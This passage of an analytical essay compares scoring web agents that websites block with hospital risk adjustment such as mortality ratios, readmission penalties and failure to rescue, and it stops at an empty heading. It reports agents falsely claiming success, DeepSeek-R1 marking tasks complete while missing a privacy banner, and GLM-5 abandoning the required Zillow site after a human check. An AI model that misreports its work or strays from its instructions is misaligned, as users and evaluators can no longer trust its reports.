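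The timing of a block also helps show whether the agent caused it. If a site refuses an agent's first request, nothing the agent did there during that run can have caused the refusal. But earlier runs from the same network address may have caused it, much as a hospital's emergency department can cause a condition that counts as present on admission. A block after dozens of rapid requests is more likely to be the agent's doing, although some sites check every visitor at checkout.

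A benchmark could use codes like Medicare's to record how much is known about each block. If the log omits the requests that led up to a block, the benchmark could count the block against the agent, as Medicare counts a condition against the hospital under code U. If the log is complete but it is still unclear why the site blocked the agent, the benchmark could excuse the block, as Medicare excuses the hospital under code W.

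The second premise is therefore only partly true for agents. A grader can usually record that a block occurred and when, but often needs evidence from outside the run to tell whether the agent caused it.

### Model, agent or product

Whether a block counts as the agent's own doing also depends on what the score rates. A web agent includes a language model, which chooses the actions, and software that carries them out. It also needs a browser and a network connection, which the developer may rent from another company. A block outside the model's control may therefore result from the developer's choice of browser service.

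| What the score rates | What should be the same for every competitor | Blocks that should count |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Agent software, browser and network | Those that follow from the model's choices, such as reloading a page repeatedly |
| Agent (model and software) | Browser and network | Also those that follow from how the software times and sends requests |
| Whole product | Only the tasks and the time of testing | Also those that follow from the browser or network address |

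If A's 20 extra blocks came from its browser service's network addresses, A should score 80% in a comparison of models and about 63% in a comparison of products. Similarly, a surgeon's rating might reasonably allow for a badly staffed intensive care unit, but a hospital's rating should not, because the hospital decides how many nurses to employ.

Skyvern's *Web Bench* provides some evidence that the browser service matters. Skyvern, a company that sells a web agent, built a benchmark of 5,750 tasks on 452 websites and divided failures into two kinds. Agent failures included poor navigation and false claims of success. Infrastructure failures included refused access, unsolved CAPTCHAs and logins that a site rejected as automated. Skyvern ran the same agent on its own browser infrastructure and on Browserbase, a commercial browser service. It found that the agent could reach more websites and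 met fewer obstacles on Skyvern's infrastructure. The comparison changed only the browser service, but Skyvern has a commercial interest in the result, and its account omits the size of the difference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran all eight of their models with the same agent software and browser settings, so differences in the scores are more likely to come from the models. But they caution that the scores describe each model within that system, and that other software might give different results. A model may do well with one set of browser tools and badly with another.

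### Poverty and readmission penalties

Some conditions are partly within a hospital's control. The longest-running American argument about such conditions is whether Medicare should adjust for patients' poverty when it penalizes hospitals for readmissions. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected.

Supporters of an allowance argue that poor patients are more likely to return for reasons a hospital cannot change. They may have nobody to look after them at home, no transport to a follow-up appointment or no money for medicines. A penalty also takes money from hospitals whose patients need the most help.

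Opponents reply that an allowance sets a lower standard for the care of poor people and hides the difference from the public. Hospitals can also act to reduce readmissions. The guide that the Nebraska Hospital Association distributes recommends careful discharge planning, patient education and monitoring after discharge. A hospital with many poor patients may have a high readmission rate partly because it does these things badly.

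Similar disagreements arise over death rates. A memo from the National Quality Forum (2021), which evaluated health care measures, records a commenter's objection that two mortality measures left out social risk factors.

Comparing patients within the same hospital can help separate the two explanations. Suppose 22% of poor patients and 18% of other patients are readmitted within 30 days. If the gap between poor and other patients at the same hospital is only 2 points, the remaining 2 points arise because poor patients more often go to hospitals with high readmission rates for everyone. Adjusting for the full 4 points would excuse those hospitals for any bad care that raises their rates. Even the 2-point gap within hospitals may not be entirely beyond their control, since a hospital can treat its poor patients worse than the rest.

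The present rule is a compromise. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Medicare sorts hospitals into five groups by the share of their stays that involve patients who also qualify for full benefits from Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Since October 2018, it has compared each hospital with the median of its group, but it does not add poverty to the model that calculates expected readmissions.

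Suppose a hospital's ratio of predicted to expected readmissions is 1.04. Under the old rule, its penalty depended on the whole 0.04 above 1. If the median in its group is 1.03, the penalty now depends on only 0.01, apart from a factor that keeps the total penalties across all hospitals about the same. The hospital still has to do as well as others with similar patients. But if most hospitals in the group provide poor aftercare, the median rises and the rule excuses them for it.

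A benchmark could group agents by browser service in the same way. This would be fairer to developers who cannot afford a better service, but the scores would no longer reflect a difference that customers notice. The benchmark could also publish the ungrouped scores so that customers could still see that difference.

### What agents do after a block

An agent's response to being blocked is its own conduct, even when the site would have blocked any agent. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied such responses in *BrowserArena* by choosing a travel site, Expedia, that reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. They wrote 220 tasks that required Expedia and gave them to five language models, all with the same agent software.

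Faced with a CAPTCHA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to another website much more often than the other models did, while OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of responses. Anupam and colleagues interpret that range as a sign that o4-mini handles CAPTCHAs better, but they counted the responses the agents tried and did not measure whether the agents completed the tasks. They also used o4-mini to classify the responses, so some of the differences between models may come from its classifications.

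Switching sites may not deserve credit here. The tasks asked for information "on Expedia", so a hotel price from another site might help a user who just wants a room, but it would not answer the question. GLM-5, one of the models in ClawBench, strayed further from its instructions. It was asked to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow. After a check for human visitors stopped it, it moved to another rental site, typed in a search and never submitted an application. The check may have been outside GLM-5's control, but it chose to leave the required site.

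An agent also has to notice an obstacle. In a second experiment, Anupam and colleagues used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably displayed a privacy banner. DeepSeek-R1, the only model of the five that could not process images, never recognised the banner, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Although a banner is usually easier to deal with than a login wall, the result shows why a grader should not rely on an agent's own account of whether it met an obstacle.

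The models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested also tended to stop in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite became idle in 131 of its 153 runs, GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69, and GPT-5.4 ended the run itself in 85. These figures cover all runs, including those without a block, so they don't measure how each model responds to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful model, took more browser actions when it failed (a median of 120) than when it succeeded (64). Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute many of the long failures to repeated attempts that achieved nothing.

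Anupam and colleagues warn that their findings may be specific to their system, since another configuration might encounter fewer CAPTCHAs on the same site. This limits what we can learn from the study about how often agents are blocked, but it matters less for comparing what different models do after being blocked.

### Failure to rescue

Hospitals measure this second stage with failure to rescue, the death rate among patients who had a complication. Whether a complication occurs depends partly on how ill the patient was, but staff can still notice it early and treat it well. The measure therefore uses complications to choose which patients to count, not to excuse deaths.

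Medicare has had a measure for surgery, which Quality Reporting Center's *CMS Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting (IQR) Program Measures for the FY 2026* (2023) lists as the death rate among surgical patients with "serious treatable complications". The word "treatable" matters because a death is weaker evidence of how well the staff responded if no treatment could have prevented it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Variations in the Quality of Care at Large Public Hospitals in Beijing*, calculated failure-to-rescue rates for 39 hospitals, using 20 major complications of medical procedures. A physician helped them decide which diagnoses were more likely to be complications than illnesses the patients already had. After adjustment for patients' condition on arrival, the rates ranged from 5.17% to 7.58%.

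The Beijing figures also show that a lower failure-to-rescue rate may not mean better care. Between 2006 and 2010, the unadjusted rate fell from 7.08% to 6.11%, while the complication rate rose from 6.59% to 14.14%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all patients who had a recorded complication and died, which rose from about 0.47% to 0.86%. Hospitals may have begun to record milder complications, which few patients die from, or patients may have had more complications of every kind. The failure-to-rescue rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

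The same problem affects comparisons between hospitals. In Beijing, hospitals with higher adjusted complication rates tended to have lower failure-to-rescue rates (a correlation of −0.50). More thorough recording at some hospitals could produce this pattern. Good prevention could also produce it, because a hospital that prevents avoidable complications is left mainly with complications in its sickest patients.

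For agents, the equivalent would be a recovery rate, the share of blocked runs in which the agent still achieves the user's goal by permitted means. Because Medicare's measure is restricted to treatable complications, the recovery rate should include only runs where a permitted alternative exists. If a task can only be done on one site and that site blocks all automated visitors, the best an agent can do is stop and report the problem honestly, which should be scored separately.

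If b is the share of runs that meet a block, s the success rate in the other runs and r the success rate in blocked runs, then

overall success rate = (1 − b) × s + b × r

Agents A and B both have an s of 0.8. With no recoveries, their overall rates are 60% and 76%, as before. If A recovered in 10 of its 25 blocked runs, r would be 0.4 and A's overall rate would rise to 70%. The formula separates the success A loses by meeting blocks from the success it loses by handling them badly, but it does not show who caused the blocks.

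As with failure to rescue, an agent can raise its recovery rate by running into more problems that are easy to recover from. Suppose Agent E works so fast that it hits 15 temporary rate limits, as well as 5 login walls. It recovers in 12 of the 20 runs, or 60%. Agent F works more slowly, hits only the 5 login walls, and recovers in one run, or 20%. E's recovery rate is three times F's, but blocks cause 8 of its runs to fail, compared with 4 of F's.

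## Whether agents have a reference population

A grader can't say that an agent copes with blocks better than expected without knowing how other agents do in similar conditions. The third premise requires a reference population for this comparison, and the fourth requires each condition to affect every rated party equally. Hospitals meet the third premise well and the fourth only roughly.

### How hospital baselines age

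Medicare's baseline covers thousands of hospitals. England has only about 150 general hospital trusts, but its standardised mortality ratio (SMR) uses routine admission records from all of them. No trust can opt out of the reference population, and a single trust has little effect on the national average.

The risks must also change slowly enough for analysts to keep their estimates up to date. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) describes how the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, which developed the current English method, responded to several years of falling death rates in English hospitals. The unit updates its models annually and compares each trust with the national average for the same financial year. Death rates keep falling between updates, so a typical trust seems to improve in the second half of the year.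 More frequent updates would reduce this effect, but a few months of data include too few patients with the less common diagnoses to estimate new rates.

*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a fall in the national mortality ratio from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, or about 6% a year. A baseline one year out of date would therefore make an average trust look about 6% better than average.

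Changes in record-keeping can also make a baseline out of date. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* says that changes in how English hospitals coded sepsis affected which patients counted as sepsis cases, and therefore the expected death rate for that diagnosis. At Mid Staffordshire, a trust that became notorious for poor care, the SMR fell from a peak of 138 in early 2006 even though the crude death rate rose slightly over the next two years. Bottle and colleagues attribute the first part of the fall to a rise in expected deaths, which seems to have come partly from fuller recording of patients' other illnesses. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* notes that a 2009 hospital guide listed the trust among the five most improved, at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling".

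Annual updates could not deal with COVID-19, because there were no earlier patients to estimate the risk from. There was no diagnosis code until April 1, 2020, according to *A Comparative Analysis of In-Hospital Mortality per Disease Groups in Germany*, which notes that hospitals later applied the code to earlier cases. An agency can leave out a new kind of patient for a few years, as Medicare did in its stroke measure, if its baseline still works for everyone else.

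### The constant risk fallacy

Even a large, up-to-date reference population can give the wrong expected rate for a particular hospital. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) cites an earlier comparison of randomised trials with non-randomised studies. On average, adjustment moved the results of the non-randomised studies further from those of the trials, making the bias worse.

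Nicholl offered the constant risk fallacy as an explanation in 2007. Adjusting for a condition whose risk varies between groups can create a difference between groups that were equal. Mohammed and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

The first is unequal recording. In their example, two hospitals each treat 7,000 equally ill patients and give equally good care, and 1,500 patients die in each. Each patient has a comorbidity index from 0 to 6, which measures how many other serious illnesses they have. One hospital records these illnesses fully, while the other often misses some.

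| Comorbidity index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk of death | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| Patients, full recording | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients, incomplete recording | 2,283 | 1,483 | 1,184 | 850 | 600 | 400 | 200 |

Multiplying patient numbers by risks gives 1,500 expected deaths at the first hospital and 743 at the second. Their SMRs are 1.00 and 2.02, even though both hospitals had the same number of deaths.

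The second problem can arise even if every record is accurate. Emergency admission predicts death because emergency patients are usually very ill, but it is only a proxy for severity. If one hospital admits many people with minor injuries as emergencies, the model predicts too many deaths there, which makes the hospital's SMR too low. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* raises the same problem with admission itself, since one hospital may readmit a patient whom another would not.

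To spot vulnerable conditions, Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age, sex and home address would stay the same, but the number of recorded illnesses and the decision to admit the patient as an emergency might change.

### Evidence from four English hospitals

Mohammed and colleagues then looked for the problem in four West Midlands hospitals, whose SMRs for 2005/06 ranged from 88 to 143 (100 means deaths were as expected). Their data covered about 286,000 admissions between April 2005 and October 2007 and included the risk of death that the Dr Foster Unit's model predicted for each one. They tested whether each condition raised the odds of death at a given hospital by more or less than the national model predicted.

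| Condition | Years with a significant difference (of 3) | Change in the odds of death beyond the national model |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | – |
| Deprivation | 0 | – |
| Age | 1 | About 1% more for each ten years of age |
| Emergency admissions in the previous year | 1 | 6% to 10% more per admission at three hospitals |
| Comorbidity index | 2 | From 8% less to 7% more per point |
| Emergency admission | 3 | 38% to 355% more |
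| Main diagnosis | 3 | Varied across 56 diagnosis groups |

They judged sex, deprivation and age safe to adjust for. The small per-point differences for comorbidity compound over the six points of the index, so 7% more per point becomes 50% more, and 8% less becomes 39% less.

A difference of this kind may arise because a hospital records the condition differently, or because the condition indicates a different level of illness there. The hospital may also treat patients with that condition unusually badly, in which case a high SMR is correct. No statistical test can tell these causes apart, so Mohammed and colleagues looked for other evidence.

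The evidence suggested that comorbidity differed between the hospitals because of how they recorded diagnoses. The hospital with the lowest SMR recorded the most illnesses per patient, but its emergency admissions, lengths of stay and crude death rate did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses, the differences between them shrank and were no longer significant in the third year.

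The explanation for emergency admission is weaker. Mohammed and colleagues point out that the share of emergency patients who stayed less than a day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%, which suggests different admission policies. But 4.6% of these short-stay patients died, compared with 10.7% of emergency patients who stayed longer. Going from the lowest share to the highest would therefore lower the average death rate for emergency patients only slightly, from about 10.1% to 9.5%, which is far too little to explain a 355% increase in the odds.

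That largest increase was at Mid Staffordshire in 2006/07. The regulator investigated the trust in 2008, focusing on emergency admissions, and found poor care that had led to unnecessary deaths. So at least part of the difference may have been a real difference in quality, which an SMR should reflect.

The Dr Foster Unit's researchers replied that the size of the error is what matters. In *Monitoring mortality* (2009), Aylin, Bottle and Jarman accept that poor coding affects the ratio but call the example with an SMR of 2.02 extreme and artificial. In an online response to *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2011), they say the effect of coding in any one year is "more modest than critics suspect", with occasional exceptions. They add that an agency that uses the ratio only to decide where to investigate need not care whether it is 118 or 122.

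Later figures support them on comorbidity. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports that leaving comorbidity out of the model changed the SMR by more than five points in only 16% of trusts. Like the Dutch results described earlier, this suggests that the fallacy is real but seriously affects only a minority of hospitals. Its effect is smaller where hospitals treat similar patients and record them in similar ways, but web agents and their conditions are much less uniform.

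### Few agents, many of them related

The largest collection of agent results has almost a million records but few from live websites. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) built it in *Messier* by combining public results with some new runs. It covers 745 agents and 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks, where each pairing of a language model with the software that operates it is a separate agent.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Agents | Tasks |
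|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in stored copies of software | 192 | 500 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer, sometimes using live websites | 82 | 361 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 10 | 300 |
| WebVoyager | Using live websites | 5 | 65 |

The collection has about 3,000 records for Online-Mind2Web, or one attempt per agent at each task. If five of the ten agents succeed at a task, the true success rate for agents of that kind could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Averaging over many tasks makes the overall rate more precise, but a grader has very little data for predicting success on a particular site or after a particular kind of block.

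Even that calculation assumes that the ten agents are independent. The 745 agents in the collection use only 343 language models, and two agents with the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents' results on a task is c, then k agents provide as much information about its success rate as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for Online-Mind2Web in this collection, so the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration.

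It is also unclear which agents belong in the reference population. Some Dutch analysts leave unusual hospitals out of theirs. Bottle and colleagues think doing so in England would make little difference, because ordinary acute trusts account for about 94% of the admissions and deaths. Agent collections have no such majority, since they contain whatever developers and researchers chose to test and publish, from experimental systems to commercial products. Leaving out a few weak agents could raise the expected success rate considerably.

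A benchmark's designers could run more agents themselves, but they would have to pay for the runs, and pay again whenever the baseline went out of date. Krsteski and colleagues spent about $10,000 to test five models on six benchmarks.

### A reference set that keeps improving

Agents improve much faster than hospitals. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, a study of software-repair tasks, note that reported success rates on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026. The failure rate fell from 66.8% to 19.1%, roughly halving each year, while the English mortality ratio fell by about 6% a year. The agent figures are for leading systems rather than the average, but a reference set of recent agents would change at a similar pace.

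Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of a benchmark's tasks. The designers first compare it with a reference set of agents that succeed on 50%, and later with a newer set that succeeds on 75%.

| Reference set | Expected success rate | Agent's success rate | Successes / expected successes | Failures / expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agents | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Newer agents | 75% | 60% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

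The agent goes from 20% more successes than expected to 20% fewer without changing. If the designers count failures instead, as an SMR counts deaths, the agent goes from 20% fewer failures than expected to 60% more.

Both comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. A customer choosing an agent today needs the newer reference set, while a developer who wants to know whether a product has improved since last year needs a fixed one. Bottle and colleagues explain that a hospital can likewise track its own progress by calculating all its expected deaths from a past year's rates.

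A fixed reference set becomes less useful as agents improve. Against a set that succeeds on 50% of tasks, no agent can have a ratio above 2, so the best agents will all be close to that limit. The set also works only while the tasks stay the same. If websites add new blocks and an unchanged agent's success rate falls from 60% to 54%, its ratio against the old set falls from 1.2 to 1.08. Someone who saw only the two ratios might conclude that the agent had got worse. The designers would have to rerun some of the old agents to find out that the websites had changed.

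### Websites that change

OSWorld shows how quickly tasks can go out of date. Its designers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Fifteen months later, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced fixes for more than 300 reported problems, which took a team of about ten people roughly two months. Many of these problems were ambiguous instructions or faulty checks present from the start, but others came from changes to websites.

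The car-rental site Budget.com, for example, began using CAPTCHAs, and the connection-testing site speedtest.net removed an export function that one task required. Some booking tasks expired when their dates passed. The team replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones and marked tasks whose websites were likely to change again. It also asked users to compare their results only with new results from the repaired benchmark.

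Conditions change for hospitals too, but illnesses do not usually become more dangerous because treatment has improved, whereas website owners do respond to agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) reports that many owners cannot tell useful agents from harmful automated traffic, so they use refusals, CAPTCHAs and strict rate limits against anything that looks automated. A successful agent that attracts many users may therefore be blocked more often than when its developer first tested it.

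The best evidence of how fast blocking is spreading concerns crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Between then and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. About 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, so one company's decision can change conditions on a large part of the web at once, while no hospital or disease has a comparable effect on Medicare's baseline.

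Blocking also varies by type of site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested news sites' homepages and found that 16.9% of reputable sites actively blocked two crawlers associated with Anthropic, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites. Fewer than half of the reputable sites that blocked both crawlers also listed both as excluded in robots.txt, the file where a site states which automated visitors it wants to keep out. A grader therefore cannot rely on that file to identify the sites that will refuse an agent.

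These figures do not give a rate for web agents. A crawler may request thousands of pages and often identifies itself by name, while a web agent usually opens a few pages in an ordinary browser. The rates for web agents given earlier, about 7% to 11%, are single measurements of different agents, so they cannot show how fast the rate is changing.

### The same block, different agents

The fourth premise fails more clearly for blocks than for most hospital conditions. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built test websites with different defences against automated visitors. In early 2026 they sent six web agents and some older automated tools to these sites and recorded which could get in and complete a short task.

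Some agents got past every defence, while others were stopped by several. Results on the same site could differ between agents running the same language model, and between models running in the same agent. Features meant to make an agent look human often made it easier to detect. The results show that a defence that only briefly delays one agent can stop another from finishing the task. They do not show how often real sites block agents, because these were test sites.

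Part of that difference comes from skill, such as noticing a verification button and clicking it correctly, and part comes from the browser or network address. A statistical test can show that a condition affects two parties differently but not whether the difference should count against them, as with emergency admissions at Mid Staffordshire.

Mohammed and colleagues' question about patients also applies to tasks. The website a task names, the number of items it asks for and whether the site requires an account would be the same for every agent, but whether a CAPTCHA appeared might depend on the agent. A benchmark could therefore adjust for the first three fairly safely, but adjusting for recorded CAPTCHAs could lead to both the constant risk fallacy and the over-adjustment described in the previous section.

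Incomplete recording can distort agent scores too. Suppose two agents are each blocked in 20 of 100 runs, and each succeeds in none of the blocked runs and 64 of the other 80. One agent reports all its blocks and the other reports only half. If the model predicts 80% success in runs without a reported block and none in runs with one, the expected number of successes is 64 for the first agent and 72 for the second. Their ratios of observed to expected successes are 1.00 and 0.89, although they performed equally well.

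### Evidence that difficulty is stable

There is also good evidence that some agent baselines can last. Lee and colleagues measured the difficulty of a software-repair task as the share of agents that failed it. They took the 125 agents that had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, split them into two groups in several ways, and checked whether both groups found the same tasks difficult. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the tasks identically.

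| How the agents were divided | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later submissions | 0.921 |
| One common software framework and all others | 0.914 |
| Higher and lower overall success | 0.894 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 0.808 |

Later agents failed less often, but mostly on the same tasks that had been hard for earlier agents. The lower correlation between the two companies' models may partly reflect the small number of agents, 12 from one and 9 from the other. These results are a serious objection to the idea that rapid replacement makes every agent baseline useless. If the ranking of tasks by difficulty stays the same, evaluators can keep a benchmark's old results and correct only for the change in the overall failure rate.

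Lee and colleagues make such a correction with two anchor agents that have results on every set of tasks in the study. They predict each task's difficulty from its description, code and tests, then use the anchors' successes and failures to adjust the predictions for a new set of tasks. This corrects the level and spread of the predictions without changing their order.

However, expected outcomes are rates, and ordering tasks correctly by difficulty does not guarantee correct rates. Suppose older agents succeed on 30% of one kind of task and 70% of another, and newer agents average 75% across the two. If the odds of success rose by the same factor for both kinds, the new rates would be about 61% and 89%. If progress was concentrated on the easier kind, they might be 55% and 95%. The order and average are the same in both cases, but the expected score of an agent that mostly attempts the harder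 tasks would differ between them.

The predictions in *DARE* show this problem. Of the four sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified had the highest correlation between predicted and actual order, 0.621, but also the largest error in predicted failure rates, an average of 25.4 percentage points per task. Using actual results from many agents should be more accurate than predicting from a task's description, but the designers would then need those results.

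Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, provide a broader test. They assembled 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks, using an early version of the *Messier* collection, and estimated an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. Their main analysis covers 497 agents and 5,230 tasks. The model is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

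so an agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The agents do not all have to attempt the same tasks, because the model places them on a common scale through the tasks they share. This is a real advantage for agent benchmarks, where most agents have results on only a few.

The estimates fit the data well. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the model assigned the higher probability to the successful one 93.7% of the time. Krsteski and colleagues later fitted the same kind of model to their larger collection. Its ranking of 74 language models correlated at 0.84 with an index from the research group Epoch AI, so pooled results can produce a reasonable measure of general ability.

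Difficulty is harder to estimate without running any agents. Krsteski and Meyer's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with measured difficulty when results were available for other tasks in the same benchmarks, and 0.225 for a benchmark their model had not seen. A new set of web tasks would therefore need its own reference runs.

The model also assumes that a task is equally difficult for every agent, apart from differences in general ability. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge that the estimated difficulty can include other things, such as whether the task is possible at all. Agents succeeded only 9% of the time on one software task that an audit had flagged for missing information, and the model simply rated the task as very difficult.

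Estimating one expected success rate for all agents on a website is acceptable if the site blocks every agent, because the expected rate falls for all of them and none looks worse than the others. It is misleading if the site blocks only some of them. Suppose a site refuses half of a group of equally able agents, and the rest succeed 90% of the time. The model estimates an expected success rate of 45% for all of them, so the refused agents appear to do badly and the others twice as well as expected.

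### Whether it holds for live websites

Lee and colleagues studied frozen tasks. Each starts from a stored copy of the software, and the same tests decide whether a repair works, so an agent in 2026 faces the same problem as an agent in 2024. Agents may still find a task easier if its solution is in their training data, but the task does not get harder through its owner's efforts to keep agents out.

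Krsteski and Meyer's collection does include a live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, but *Messier*, the fuller version, has results from only ten agents on it. Splitting them into earlier and later agents would leave about five per group, too few to measure each task's difficulty precisely. It would also be unclear whether a low correlation between the groups meant that later agents had difficulty with different tasks or that the websites had changed between the two sets of runs.

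Some of a web task's difficulty is probably stable. Comparing twelve flights under five conditions should remain harder than finding a shop's opening hours, whichever agents attempt it. Benchmark designers could estimate this difficulty from old results and correct the level with a few anchor agents. Blocks are much less likely to be stable, because they depend on the website's current rules and on which agent is visiting. A baseline from old runs would therefore be less reliable for blocks, which a grader wants to excuse, than for the difficulties that a grader does not want to excuse.

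## Replacing the baseline with experiments

Old runs are a poor guide to a new website block, but evaluators of agents can run experiments that health agencies cannot. Only one hospital can treat a given heart attack, while an evaluator can give the same task to every agent, run it again a week later, and break the website on purpose. Each experiment produces its own expected outcome, so the evaluator may not need a reference population.

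### The same tasks for every agent

Most of the SMR's faults arise because hospitals treat different patients. If every agent attempts the same tasks, every agent has the same expected number of successes. If that number is 50, agents that succeed on 60 and 66 tasks have ratios of 1.20 and 1.32, and any other expected number would leave them in the same order. The evaluator can therefore rank agents by success rate without knowing how hard the tasks are. Using the same tasks also rules out the reversals that Roessler and colleagues demonstrated, in which a better hospital gets a worse ratio.

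Giving agents the same tasks doesn't ensure that websites will respond to each agent in the same way. WebVoyager's designers tried to leave out sites with CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues note that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show them. Two agents attempting the same Amazon task an hour apart can therefore see different pages.

The agent's set-up also affects how often websites block it. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains web agents by reinforcement learning, reviewed 100 failed runs on Online-Mind2Web and attributed 51 to access restrictions, CAPTCHAs and pages that would not load. Its agent ran without a "stealth" browser service. Tang and colleagues attributed only about 13% of another agent's failures on the same benchmark to access walls. In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues found anti-bot walls in 8 of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shares differ partly because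 *OpenWebRL* also counts loading failures, but the runs also differed in agent, browser and date.

One response is to remove the sites that refuse a particular laboratory's network. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, dropped nine such sites, which accounted for 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks. It also cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 by removing outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. The study used the same reduced lists for every version of its agent, so comparisons between versions are fair. But it warns that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full benchmarks. A laboratory on another network might also have to drop different sites.

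### A reference agent running alongside

An evaluator can measure conditions during the test by having a fixed reference agent attempt each task at the same time as the agent under test. The reference agent in *FocusMem* ran before the comparison, so it could not detect blocks that appeared later.

Suppose Agent A attempts 100 tasks with a reference agent running alongside. A is blocked in 20 runs and succeeds in 56 of the other 80.

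| | Reference agent blocked | Reference agent not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A blocked | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Agent A not blocked | 3 | 77 | 80 |

The 8 shared blocks suggest the site was down or was refusing visitors besides A. Excusing only these blocks gives A a score of 56/92, or 60.9%, compared with 56% for excusing none and 70% for excusing all.

In the other 12 cases, the site let in at least one automated visitor at about the same time. This rules out a general outage and a ban on all agents. It does not prove that A caused the block or could have avoided it. The site may challenge visitors at random, or it may have barred A's network address because of a previous user's behavior.

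The 3 blocks that only the reference agent met help estimate the role of chance. If the two agents were equally likely to be blocked, the 15 unshared blocks would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 by chance only about 3.5% of the time. A is therefore probably blocked more often than the reference agent, by an estimated 9 runs in 100. This estimate can be used to correct A's total, but not to identify which of the 12 blocks A would have avoided with better luck.

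To find the cause, the evaluator can change one component at a time, for example by running A's model and software through the reference agent's browser and network. If most of the 12 blocks disappear, the browser or network probably caused them. If they remain, the cause is more likely what the model did or how its software sent requests.

Shared blocks can mislead as well. If both agents use the same browser service and a site refuses that service, the comparison excuses A for its developer's choice of service. ClawBench has this limitation. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly found anti-bot walls among 40 tasks that every model failed, on sites such as Instacart, Zillow and Indeed. A person had completed these tasks, but the eight models shared one set-up, so their failures help explain a block little more than a single reference agent's failure would. Two agents running at the same time from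 one network address may also exceed a rate limit that neither would have reached alone.

Agreement between agents is more convincing when the error message shows the cause. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes four business software tasks that every model failed with the message "Catalog item not found", because the test site lacked the item. The researchers still counted these tasks as failures, which lowered every model's score by the same amount and did not change their ranking.

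A single reference run is also subject to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words turned off. At that level, the gap between the scores of two equally good agents, each run once, would have a standard deviation of more than 2 points. Averaging four runs of each agent would halve it. Live websites probably add more variation.

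### Human checks and repeated visits

When a site blocks an agent, a person can open the same page in an ordinary browser on another network. If the page fails there too, the site is probably down. If it opens, the site is treating the agent differently, but the reason could be automation in general, the network address or the agent's behaviour. The person can then repeat the check on the agent's own network. If the ordinary browser is refused only there, the address is the likely reason, although the agent's own requests may have caused the site to bar that address during the run. Running the check before the run as well as after it would reveal this.

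These checks take human time and have to happen quickly, before the site changes. Opening a page also does not show that the whole task was possible, since a login wall may appear only at checkout.

Repeated visits can separate temporary blocks from lasting ones. A block that is gone by the next day was probably an outage or a rate limit, while one that persists for weeks suggests a policy or a banned address. A few visits may not be enough, because a site that randomly blocks half of all automated visits will block three in a row one time in eight.

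The evaluator should repeat every task on a fixed schedule, because repeating only the failures inflates the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* likewise recommends running public coding benchmarks at several times of day and on several days. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model slows down when it is busy, but they did not measure the effect.

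### Copies of websites

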